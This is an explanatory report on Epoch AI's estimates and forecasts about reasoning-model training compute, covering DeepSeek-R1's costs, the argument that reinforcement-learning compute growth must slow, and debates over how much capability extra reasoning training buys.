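# Epoch AI on how far reasoning models can scale

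## Reasoning models, Epoch AI and how training compute is estimated

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It learns to do this in training by attempting many hard problems and having each attempt graded. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It announced a much stronger successor, o3, that December and released it in April 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which was roughly equal to o1, in January 2025. All of these models did far better than earlier models at mathematics and programming.

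Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that measures trends in AI, has been asking since early 2025 how long developers can keep getting improvements this way. The answer depends partly on how much computation the new kind of training already uses, which most developers don't disclose. DeepSeek published enough for an outsider to attempt an estimate.

### Pre-training and reasoning training

Pre-training is the first stage and has traditionally been by far the largest. Developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it made R1.

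*How far can reasoning models scale?* (Josh You, 2025), which forecast that growth of the newer stage would slow, calls that stage "reasoning training". The model tries to solve difficult problems, and reinforcement learning updates it to make whatever led to success more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in detail for R1-Zero, the experimental version that preceded R1.

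At each step they draw 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each. A program does the grading. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 or 0; for a programming problem it runs the code against a set of tests. (A second reward covers the format of the answer.) The program then rescales each grade against the other answers to the same question:

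```
advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, while limiting how far the model can drift. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A weak model would rarely get any answers right, which is one reason the method needs a strong pre-trained model to start from.

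The training loop grades only the result, not the reasoning. Long chains of thought still appear because a model that spends more tokens can try a second approach or recheck a doubtful step, which helps on hard problems. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew steadily longer, and words like "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped, which is fairly good evidence that the longer reasoning caused some of the improvement. Guo and colleagues attribute much of the basis for this reasoning to pre-training, since V3 had already been trained on a large amount of worked mathematics and code.

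This training loop depends on accurate grading. The DeepSeek team left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness was hard to determine. No rule can grade helpfulness, so the team used a second model to score it. They found that with too much of this training, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

Long answers also take more inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses each time it answers and which grows with the number of tokens written. Before reasoning training, extra inference compute helped little. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *The promise of reasoning models*, notes that models like the original GPT-4 soon stopped improving when users told them to think for longer. Reasoning training also requires a lot of inference, since the model has to write out every answer before it can be graded.

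### Epoch AI and its newsletter

Epoch AI began in 2022 by collecting data on AI models. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, says that its mission is to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading, and that it takes no position on AI policy or on whether faster progress would be good. According to its annual report for 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026), it had 21 full-time staff and spent $5 million that year. It tracks chips and data centres, writes and runs benchmarks, and combines benchmark scores into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

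Most of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Its grants listed in Epoch's *Our funding* add up to about $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also does paid work, and its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which are among the companies it studies. In 2025 an investment firm, Sequoia Capital Global Equities, commissioned research from Epoch on trends in the scaling of reinforcement learning, the subject of this report. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

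Epoch discloses all this now, but it has not always been so open. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known benchmark, and Epoch told only the contributors who asked, which Sevilla calls a mistake. The conflict seems less worrying for compute estimates than for benchmarks, because the inputs are mostly public and anyone can redo the calculations.

The estimates and forecasts that matter most here appeared in *Gradient Updates*, a weekly newsletter that Epoch launched in December 2024. Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher there, led it and wrote most of the early issues. In *Announcing Gradient Updates*, Erdil (2024) said the issues would be less formal than full-length papers. Epoch AI states on its *Gradient Updates* page that the posts give their writers' views, which it does not necessarily endorse, so what people cite as Epoch's view of reasoning models is often the view of one researcher.

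### Estimating the compute behind DeepSeek-R1

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training runs take so many that researchers write the totals using powers of ten. For example, 3e24 FLOP means 3 followed by 24 zeros.

For pre-training, a simple rule gets close to the true total. Each parameter costs about 2 FLOP when the model processes a token and about 4 more when it learns from it, so the total is 6 × parameters × tokens. DeepSeek-V3 needs one adjustment. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any given token, and only those active parameters count. Erdil does the sum in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*:

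```
6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP
```

He rounds this to 3e24. DeepSeek had also disclosed using about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Together, the compute and chip-hour figures imply that the chips ran at about 23% of their theoretical peak, which is modest but believable for a model of this design.

The reasoning stage follows the same logic, except that the tokens are ones the model wrote itself:

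```
8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens
2.1 trillion tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6.2e23 FLOP
```

Erdil gives 6.1e23, which differs only by rounding. He uses 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6 because V3's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones, requires an unusual amount of arithmetic. At answer lengths around 4,000 tokens, it roughly doubles the compute needed to generate a token, from 2 FLOP per parameter to 4, and learning adds the usual 4.

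To convert this to dollars, he assumes that the chips worked about as efficiently as in pre-training. The reasoning stage then costs a little under a fifth of $5.3 million, or about $1 million. As a check, he prices the same 2 trillion tokens at what DeepSeek charged its customers, which gives $2.2 million at the full rate and $600,000 at a discounted one. R1 went through a second round of reinforcement learning after R1-Zero, so he could have doubled his estimate, but he keeps $1 million for the whole path from V3 to R1 and thinks it is about as likely to be too high as too low. You's version of the estimate, from a few months later, is 2 trillion tokens, 6e23 FLOP and about 20% of the cost of pre-training.

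Erdil read the number of steps and the average answer length off figures in DeepSeek's paper. The first version of the paper did not give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so he guessed both, using the values from an earlier DeepSeek project. He called this the biggest uncertainty in the calculation and wrote that the true number of questions might be half as large, which would halve the result.

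It turned out to be much smaller than that. Later in 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper along with new documents, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives most of the missing numbers.

| | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (R1-Zero) | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
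| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Length of an answer | 4,000 tokens on average | at most 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Chip time from V3 to R1 | about $1 million | $294,000 |

The dollar estimate was too high by a factor of about 3.5, which is respectable for a calculation of this kind, but the token estimate was much further off. Even if every answer had run to the maximum length, R1-Zero would have generated about 210 billion tokens, a tenth of Erdil's figure. At the average length he used, the total would have been only 21 billion.

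The two errors differ in size because the chips probably did much less arithmetic per hour than Erdil assumed. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours. At the efficiency of pre-training, the chips would have done about 1.3e23 FLOP in that time, a fifth of his estimate. At 4,000 tokens per answer, the real total would be nearer 6e21 FLOP, with the chips running at around 1% of their peak. Erdil had considered an efficiency of around 5% but dismissed it as unrealistic.

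All the training that turned V3 into R1 took between 5% and 6% as many chip-hours as pre-training, well short of 20%. None of these figures includes failed experiments or salaries. R1 is the best-documented case. Outsiders don't know the parameter or token counts for o1 and o3, and R1 is useful mainly as a stand-in for them, so an error in the R1 figure carries over into guesses about OpenAI's models.

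### What Barnett inferred from the price

Barnett, also a researcher at Epoch, considered Erdil's $1 million figure the most telling fact about the new models. Leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars pre-training a single model. If such a cheap stage had produced gains this large, and accuracy kept rising with more training, as DeepSeek's curves suggested, then "much better results" should follow soon, once companies raised their spending by another few orders of magnitude.

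The inference depends on how much companies are spending at the start. If performance improves by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute, a company spending $1 million can afford two or three such increases in quick succession, while a company already spending $1 billion can't. DeepSeek's later figures put the starting point even lower, which supports Barnett's case. They don't show how much of the result was due to the $1 million spent on reasoning training. Erdil thought most of the difficulty was in having a good, cheap base model. If so, the reasoning stage was cheap because pre-training had already provided most of what it needed.

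Barnett expected the gains to be concentrated in what he calls pure reasoning tasks, where pre-training data already holds much of the relevant knowledge and a computer can easily check a solution. Mathematics is the obvious example, and he gave about a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would prove arbitrary theorems better than top human mathematicians. He contrasts this with video editing, where the skill of judging a cut is hardly written down anywhere and feedback on a particular edit is slow and expensive. He thought most economically valuable work was more like video editing, so he expected AI workers that could reliably operate a computer to arrive well after superhuman AI mathematicians.

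Barnett also doubted that reasoning models would upset the economics of the industry. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that if the next hundredfold increase in compute went into longer thinking for customers, AI companies would lose the advantage of paying once for training and then serving each extra user cheaply. Ord also raised the opposite possibility, that companies would use most of their inference internally to generate training data for the next model. Barnett guessed that the two effects would roughly cancel out, as similar trade-offs had in the past, though he admitted he had very little data.

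### The departures to Mechanize

In April 2025, Barnett and Erdil left Epoch with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder and associate director of the institute, to start Mechanize, a company that would build simulated work environments and training data with the aim of automating all ordinary labour. Sevilla counts one more departing employee. The founders' reasons were partly commercial. Fortune quotes a figure from the company's website of around $60 trillion a year for the world's wages. The plan also fits Barnett's diagnosis, because if most jobs are hard to automate for lack of training data and graders, a company could make a business of supplying both. Critics thought the venture odd for staff of a neutral research institute, and the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor.

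Until then, many readers had associated Epoch with Erdil's long timelines to AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, and his timelines are still relatively long. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040.

Sevilla is still Epoch's chief executive. Jean-Stanislas Denain leads its Insights Team, according to *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026). He, You, Anson Ho and Greg Burnham are among the newsletter's regular authors. You's article on how far reasoning training could scale came out in May 2025, the month after the departures, and used Erdil's estimate for R1 as one of its main inputs.

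## The argument that growth in reasoning compute must slow

In May 2025, Josh You argued in a piece published by Epoch AI that reasoning training compute couldn't keep growing at its recent rate. OpenAI used ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1, and released the two models about four months apart. That pace is equivalent to about a thousandfold a year, while the total training compute of the largest runs was growing only about fourfold a year. Reasoning training is part of total training, so it can't keep outgrowing the total.

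While the reasoning stage is small, a company can multiply its compute without adding much to the total. If the stage takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. If it already takes as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as large, and the company needs far more chips or far more time. Josh You expects growth in reasoning compute to slow at about that point to fourfold a year, the growth rate of training compute overall. A tenfold increase would then take 20 months.

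### The jump from o1 to o3

The tenfold figure comes from a chart OpenAI showed at o3's launch, which plots AIME scores against training compute. The presenters never explained what the compute axis measured. You thinks it almost certainly covers reasoning training alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. Leading models struggled with AIME until late 2024, so a model with that little total compute would probably have failed almost every problem. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 and stop most of them early in pre-training, which makes little sense.

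This reading of the axis is convincing. The growth rate is less certain because it depends on a single jump and on release dates, which may not match the training dates.

### Clues to the starting point

Estimating when the two growth rates would meet also requires knowing how far reasoning training was below the frontier in early 2025. OpenAI hasn't published this. Epoch AI lists o1 and o3 among the models that probably took more than 1e25 FLOP in total to train, but gives no figure for either. When developers don't disclose training compute, Epoch AI usually infers it from benchmark scores, but that method doesn't work when a model also gains from extra inference compute.

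Josh You therefore looked for stand-ins. He took Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 6e23 FLOP, as a baseline, with reservations. OpenAI's o1 cost much more to run, so it was probably a larger model, and each training token would have taken more compute. It's unclear which company trained more efficiently. DeepSeek had fewer chips and more reason to economise, but OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023.

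Nvidia and Microsoft had disclosed more. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from one of Meta's Llama models and reported that the reinforcement learning took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. An H100 can do about 1e15 operations a second, and You assumes that the chips ran at 30% of that peak:

```
140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 1.5e23 FLOP
```

That is less than 1% of the compute that went into pre-training the original Llama model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters, needed far less. It went through 90 training steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. You reads an average answer length of roughly 10,000 tokens off a graph in Microsoft's report:

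```
90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens
460 million tokens × 14 billion parameters × 6 FLOP ≈ 4e19 FLOP
```

Nvidia's and Microsoft's models both score well on benchmarks, and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra is comparable to R1 and o1. Josh You still doubts that much can be inferred from them about o1 or o3. Before any reinforcement learning, Nvidia had trained its model on reasoning from R1, and Microsoft had used reasoning from o3-mini. A model that starts by imitating a stronger one has less left to learn, so its reinforcement learning can take little compute. These cases also make it less clear what counts as reasoning training, since part of the improvement came from ordinary training on examples.

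The last clue comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on this stage. He said that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions and then billions. It is unclear whether the two small figures describe real models or are just an example, and Amodei could only guess at what competitors spent. But he clearly believed that nobody had reached hundreds of millions yet. At DeepSeek-V3's prices, where about $6 million bought 3e24 FLOP, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy 1e26 FLOP or more.

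Josh You concludes that o1, and most likely o3, were below the frontier but probably not by many orders of magnitude, because two known models had used more than 1e23 FLOP on reasoning training. DeepSeek's later disclosures weaken the claim about the size of the gap, since they put R1-Zero between 6e21 and 1.3e23 FLOP.

### Months to convergence

Josh You writes that if the leading reasoning models were near R1's scale and their reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would probably converge with the frontier "by 2026". He doesn't show the calculation, so the one below is a reconstruction from his inputs.

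Reasoning training starts at 6e23 FLOP and the frontier at 1e26, so the gap is about 170-fold, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. The frontier keeps moving while reasoning training catches up, so its growth has to come off the closing speed. If reasoning compute grows tenfold every *m* months:

```
months to convergence = log10(frontier / reasoning compute) / (1/m − log10(4)/12)

for m = 4:  2.22 / (0.25 − 0.05) ≈ 11 months
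```

If reasoning compute grows tenfold every three months, convergence would take about 8 months, or about 15 months if tenfold growth takes five months. Counting from May 2025, it would happen between January and August 2026.

The starting gap is the least certain input. Epoch AI's data contain one model from early 2025 above 1e26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, which it estimates at 4.6e26 FLOP. The true frontier may therefore have been several times higher than 1e26 FLOP.

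| Reasoning compute at the start | Frontier | Gap | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6e24 FLOP (o3, if o1 matched Erdil's figure for R1) | 1e26 | 17× | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 6e23 FLOP (Erdil's figure for R1) | 1e26 | 170× | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 6e23 FLOP | 4.6e26 (Grok-3) | 770× | 10 months | 14 months | 19 months |
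| 6e21 FLOP (low figure for R1-Zero) | 1e26 | 17,000× | 15 months | 21 months | 28 months |

The argument holds despite poor data about its starting point, because a gap ten times larger would delay convergence by only five months at the middle rate. Even if Erdil's figure was a hundred times too high, convergence would come in early 2027, less than a year later than You forecast.

### Slower compute growth and slower progress

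Josh You firmly claims that growth in reasoning compute must slow, but makes only a tentative claim about progress. The claim about compute is close to arithmetic. Reasoning compute could keep growing tenfold every few months only if total training compute also grew hundreds of times a year, and nobody can build chips that fast. If companies ran short of suitable training problems, the slowdown would come even sooner.

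Josh You tentatively suggested that progress in reasoning models "may slow down as well". He had no rigorous scaling laws for reasoning training, only charts from OpenAI and DeepSeek on which accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute. If that pattern held and nothing else changed, these gains would come at a fifth of the pace once each tenfold increase took 20 months instead of four. But he allowed that better data or algorithms may have caused most of the progress so far, in which case improvement could stay fast. He also warned that developers may need many side experiments to find out which problems and reward models work, and that if this overhead persists, reasoning training might not scale as far as expected. Still, he thought it very likely that reasoning models could improve beyond o3.

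Some of the press coverage confused growth in compute with growth in performance. TechCrunch's *Improvements in ‘reasoning’ AI models may slow down soon, analysis finds* reports that "performance gains" from standard training are quadrupling every year and those from reinforcement learning are growing tenfold every three to five months. Both are You's figures for compute, and on the charts he relied on, each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points to a test score. The headline of TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) changed his "may" to "will". The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* distinguished compute from performance.

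### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, three months after You's article. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

The explanation starts from the same imbalance that You described. Until the first reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, which is everything that comes after it, including reasoning training. With the new techniques, tripling post-training did at least as much good as tripling pre-training, and it cost far less. Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers:

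| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older techniques | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning techniques, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The amounts aren't estimates of what OpenAI paid. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 cost a little less than the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4. The tenfold saving in pre-training is rough, since it is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

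OpenAI could have applied the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got a better model, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time. A larger model takes longer to work through its training tasks, which makes every experiment slower and more expensive. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality post-training data. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Lower running costs may have been another motive, though Epoch isn't sure how much they mattered.

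Chips were scarce too. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 1e27 FLOP would occupy 200,000 H100s for more than six months at 30% of peak throughput, and OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve customers and run experiments.

OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute nonetheless rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The comparison of final training runs is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 differ. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 took 6.4e25 FLOP, but its estimate of the hardware and duration of the run, 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, would give between 9e25 and 4e26 FLOP at 30% efficiency.

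GPT-5 complicates You's picture of reasoning training climbing towards a rising frontier. In Epoch's illustration, post-training goes from 1% of pre-training to 10% with no increase in post-training spending, because pre-training shrinks. Another tenfold increase would make the two equal, with the total still well below GPT-4.5's. A company in that position could keep enlarging both stages until the whole run reached the frontier. Reasoning training can therefore catch up with a model's own pre-training some time before it reaches the limit You had in mind.

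Epoch AI expected that limit to take effect soon. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, tripling it would soon mean roughly tripling the entire training budget, so the pace could hardly last much more than a year. Pre-training would then become worth scaling again, so Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would use much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, though a shortage of pre-training data or RL environments could prevent this.

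### Whether convergence happened

OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction. Epoch AI says in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that it has limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. Because the labs are secretive, it remains unclear whether reasoning training has caught up at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

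The indirect evidence suggests convergence. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the labs were concentrating on scaling reinforcement learning compute and that this was producing major gains. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had argued for this strategy in summer 2025, so it had some stake in being right.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, offers a clearer case from outside the top labs. To make Composer 1.5, it took the pre-trained model behind Composer 1 and applied 20 times as much reinforcement learning. According to Digital Applied, a marketing firm that writes about AI tools, the post-training took more compute than the base model's pre-training. So a developer can use more compute for reasoning training than for pre-training and get a product it wants to sell. But Cursor's run was presumably far smaller than the largest ones, so it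 is weak evidence about the frontier.

Spending on reasoning training may also catch up with spending on pre-training before its FLOP does. Chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating answers, which uses them less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak in pre-training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning (1% to 10% in their appendix). A reasoning stage that costs as much as pre-training could therefore use only a fraction of the FLOP. Because companies have limited budgets, growth in reasoning compute could slow before its FLOP matches that of pre-training.

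Reasoning training need not stop growing once it uses as much compute as pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates the best way to split a training budget and finds that extra pre-training is worth more at small budgets, but that reinforcement learning should get a growing share as the budget rises. However, once reasoning training takes half of all training compute, raising its share further can at most double it.

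### How fast total compute can grow

After convergence, a company can expand reasoning training only by making its final training runs larger, which it can do by giving them more of the chips it already has. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent 9.6% of its R&D compute budget in 2024 on the final runs of models it released. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model family, the share falls to about 12%.

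On these figures, OpenAI could have tripled the compute in its final training runs by moving about a fifth of its R&D compute budget into them. That would sustain the old rate of fourfold growth per year for about another year, but leave less compute for the experiments a lab uses to learn what to train on. The figures are shares of spending, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably already use a larger share of the actual FLOP, which leaves less room to expand them this way.

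The other way is to get more chips. OpenAI had data centres with 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than that, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it quadrupled in each of the two years. Compute for R&D grew more slowly than the total in 2025, because serving customers took a larger share and left about half for R&D.

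Compute has kept growing fast in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would turn OpenAI's threefold growth in spending into nearly fourfold growth in computing power. But Epoch AI noted in May that GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026, which could cancel that gain. Either way, the big labs' compute is still growing at roughly the rate Josh You expected reasoning training to slow to.

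The labs can't hold that rate indefinitely, because the world's supply of compute is growing more slowly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The labs have outpaced that growth by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI estimated that the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier groups inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its September estimates for them add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. That is 38% of the roughly 16 million it thinks were running, or 51% if new chips take six months to install instead of three.

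Epoch considers a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. Their growth would have to fall towards the industry's well before they owned all the compute. To keep growing fourfold after that, the world's spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. If reasoning compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, a tenfold increase would take 30 months. Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop when growth slows, since even flat spending would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

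## How much capability extra reasoning training buys

Once growth slows, a tenfold increase in reasoning training takes 20 to 30 months instead of four. How much that matters depends on how much capability a tenfold increase adds. Josh You had only a few company charts to judge this from. Researchers have since tried to measure it, and their results differ widely.

### The gain in units of pre-training

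In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked how much more pre-training GPT-4o, the likely base of o1, would have needed to match o1's scores. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. To find it, they took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) relating pre-training compute to the score on a benchmark. They then read off the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided:

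```
compute-equivalent gain =
    compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score
    / pre-training compute of the base model
```

If the base model took 1e25 FLOP and the curve reaches the reasoning model's score at 9e25, the gain is 9. The estimated gain was about that for o1-high, the version of o1 that thinks longest, on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across other OpenAI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two mathematics benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, centred near 10. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than their base models, which is very little for a gain of this size.

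About 10% of the benchmarks checked showed essentially no gain, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. But benchmarks tend to have clear right answers, and reasoning models are best suited to such tasks.

Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", and they assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus some reasoning training. They credited training with the improvement that remained when extended thinking was off, and longer thinking with the rest. The two contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is about threefold each.

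They describe parts of their method as "quite suspicious". Each curve rests on few models, some benchmark questions may have leaked into training data, and outsiders can only guess which base model goes with which reasoning model. The newer models behind each curve also had better pre-training methods. The fit attributes that improvement to compute, so it overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning. The result also covers only the step from no reasoning training to some, so it doesn't show how much the next tenfold increase will add.

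### Ord's two slopes

Toby Ord tackled the next increase directly in October 2025. OpenAI had launched o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, one plotted against reasoning training compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and span about a hundredfold. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads them as follows:

```
inference:           20% to 80% over 100×  =  30 points per tenfold increase
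reasoning training:  33% to 66% over 100×  =  16.5 points per tenfold increase
```

Ord treats the training slope as half the inference slope, so reasoning training needs twice as many orders of magnitude to produce the same gain. A 100-fold increase in inference compute adds 60 points, and by this estimate matching that takes 10,000 times more reasoning training.

The slope sits in the exponent, so small differences in reading the chart have large effects:

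| Points gained from 100× reasoning training | Reasoning training needed to match 100× inference |
|---|---|
| 28 | 19,000× |
| 30 (exactly half the inference slope) | 10,000× |
| 31 (the o3 chart) | 7,400× |
| 33 (Ord's reading of the o1 chart) | 4,300× |
| 38 | 1,400× |

The answer would be about 4.5 times as large if the true gain were five points lower than Ord's reading, and about a third as large if it were five points higher. The calculation also assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line. If the points lie on the middle of an S-curve, as Ord presumes, the same o1 readings give about 11,000×. The exact figure is uncertain, but only a huge misreading would make the two slopes equal.

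The best check is the chart from o3's launch, which shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reasoning training grows 10,000-fold. Ord also notes that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times as much reasoning training. A half-sized slope would give about the same ratio, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2. GPT-5 has a similar lead over o3, but OpenAI hasn't said how much reasoning training GPT-5 had, so that comparison adds little.

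Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning provides very little information for the compute it uses. A model may write 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pre-training it can learn from every token.

Ord then compares reasoning training with pre-training. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more training compute, the usual step between GPT generations, improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference. Doubling the orders of magnitude again, from three to six, means that one such step takes a million times more reasoning training. This chain of rough estimates leads to the testable prediction that tenfold more reasoning training helps only about as much as 2.2 times more pre-training. If the two kinds of gain add up, a company should stop raising reasoning training's share of training compute at about a quarter.

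Some companies have gone further. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggests the company used as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training, and Cursor reportedly used more for reasoning training than for pre-training with Composer 1.5. Either they were getting better returns than Ord estimates, or they wanted abilities that more pre-training wouldn't have given them.

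Ord expected a further tenfold increase to produce one more jump in reasoning ability, after which scaling would no longer be cheap. A revised version a month later, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two" from a 10- or 100-fold increase.

### How much comes from longer answers

Ord also argues that most of the gain from reasoning training comes from longer answers, which add to the cost of every run. His evidence is the Claude data that Ho and Berg used. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Ho and Berg's split attributes some of the benefit of longer answers to training. Ord instead draws a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and measures how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls below it at the same length.

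| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's method handles length better, but the shares aren't directly comparable with Ho and Berg's, because Ho and Berg measured the gain in equivalent compute and Ord measures it in percentage points. The table also can't show how much a longer answer would help without reasoning training, and Ord accepts that the training made it worthwhile to write chains of thought about 30 times as long. The data do support Ord's point that most of the gain comes with a higher cost per use.

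### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain answered Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agrees that for tasks a model can already solve, more inference is often more efficient than more reasoning training, and that the training unlocks new tasks largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. He disputes how bad the returns are and how long the cost lasts.

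He finds the chart data too thin for strong conclusions about the returns, because there are few points and outsiders don't know the training details. He also objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord's November version had already reproduced a copy with relative numbers, and these confirm the hundredfold range.

Denain argues more convincingly that the slope depends on the algorithm. In experiments at Meta, a newer training recipe called ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast with added compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI's slope doubled in the same way, Ord's 10,000× would fall to 100×. Denain cautions that those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. Still, OpenAI had little reason to make reasoning training efficient while it was a small part of the cost, so o1 and o3 may be poor guides to later models.

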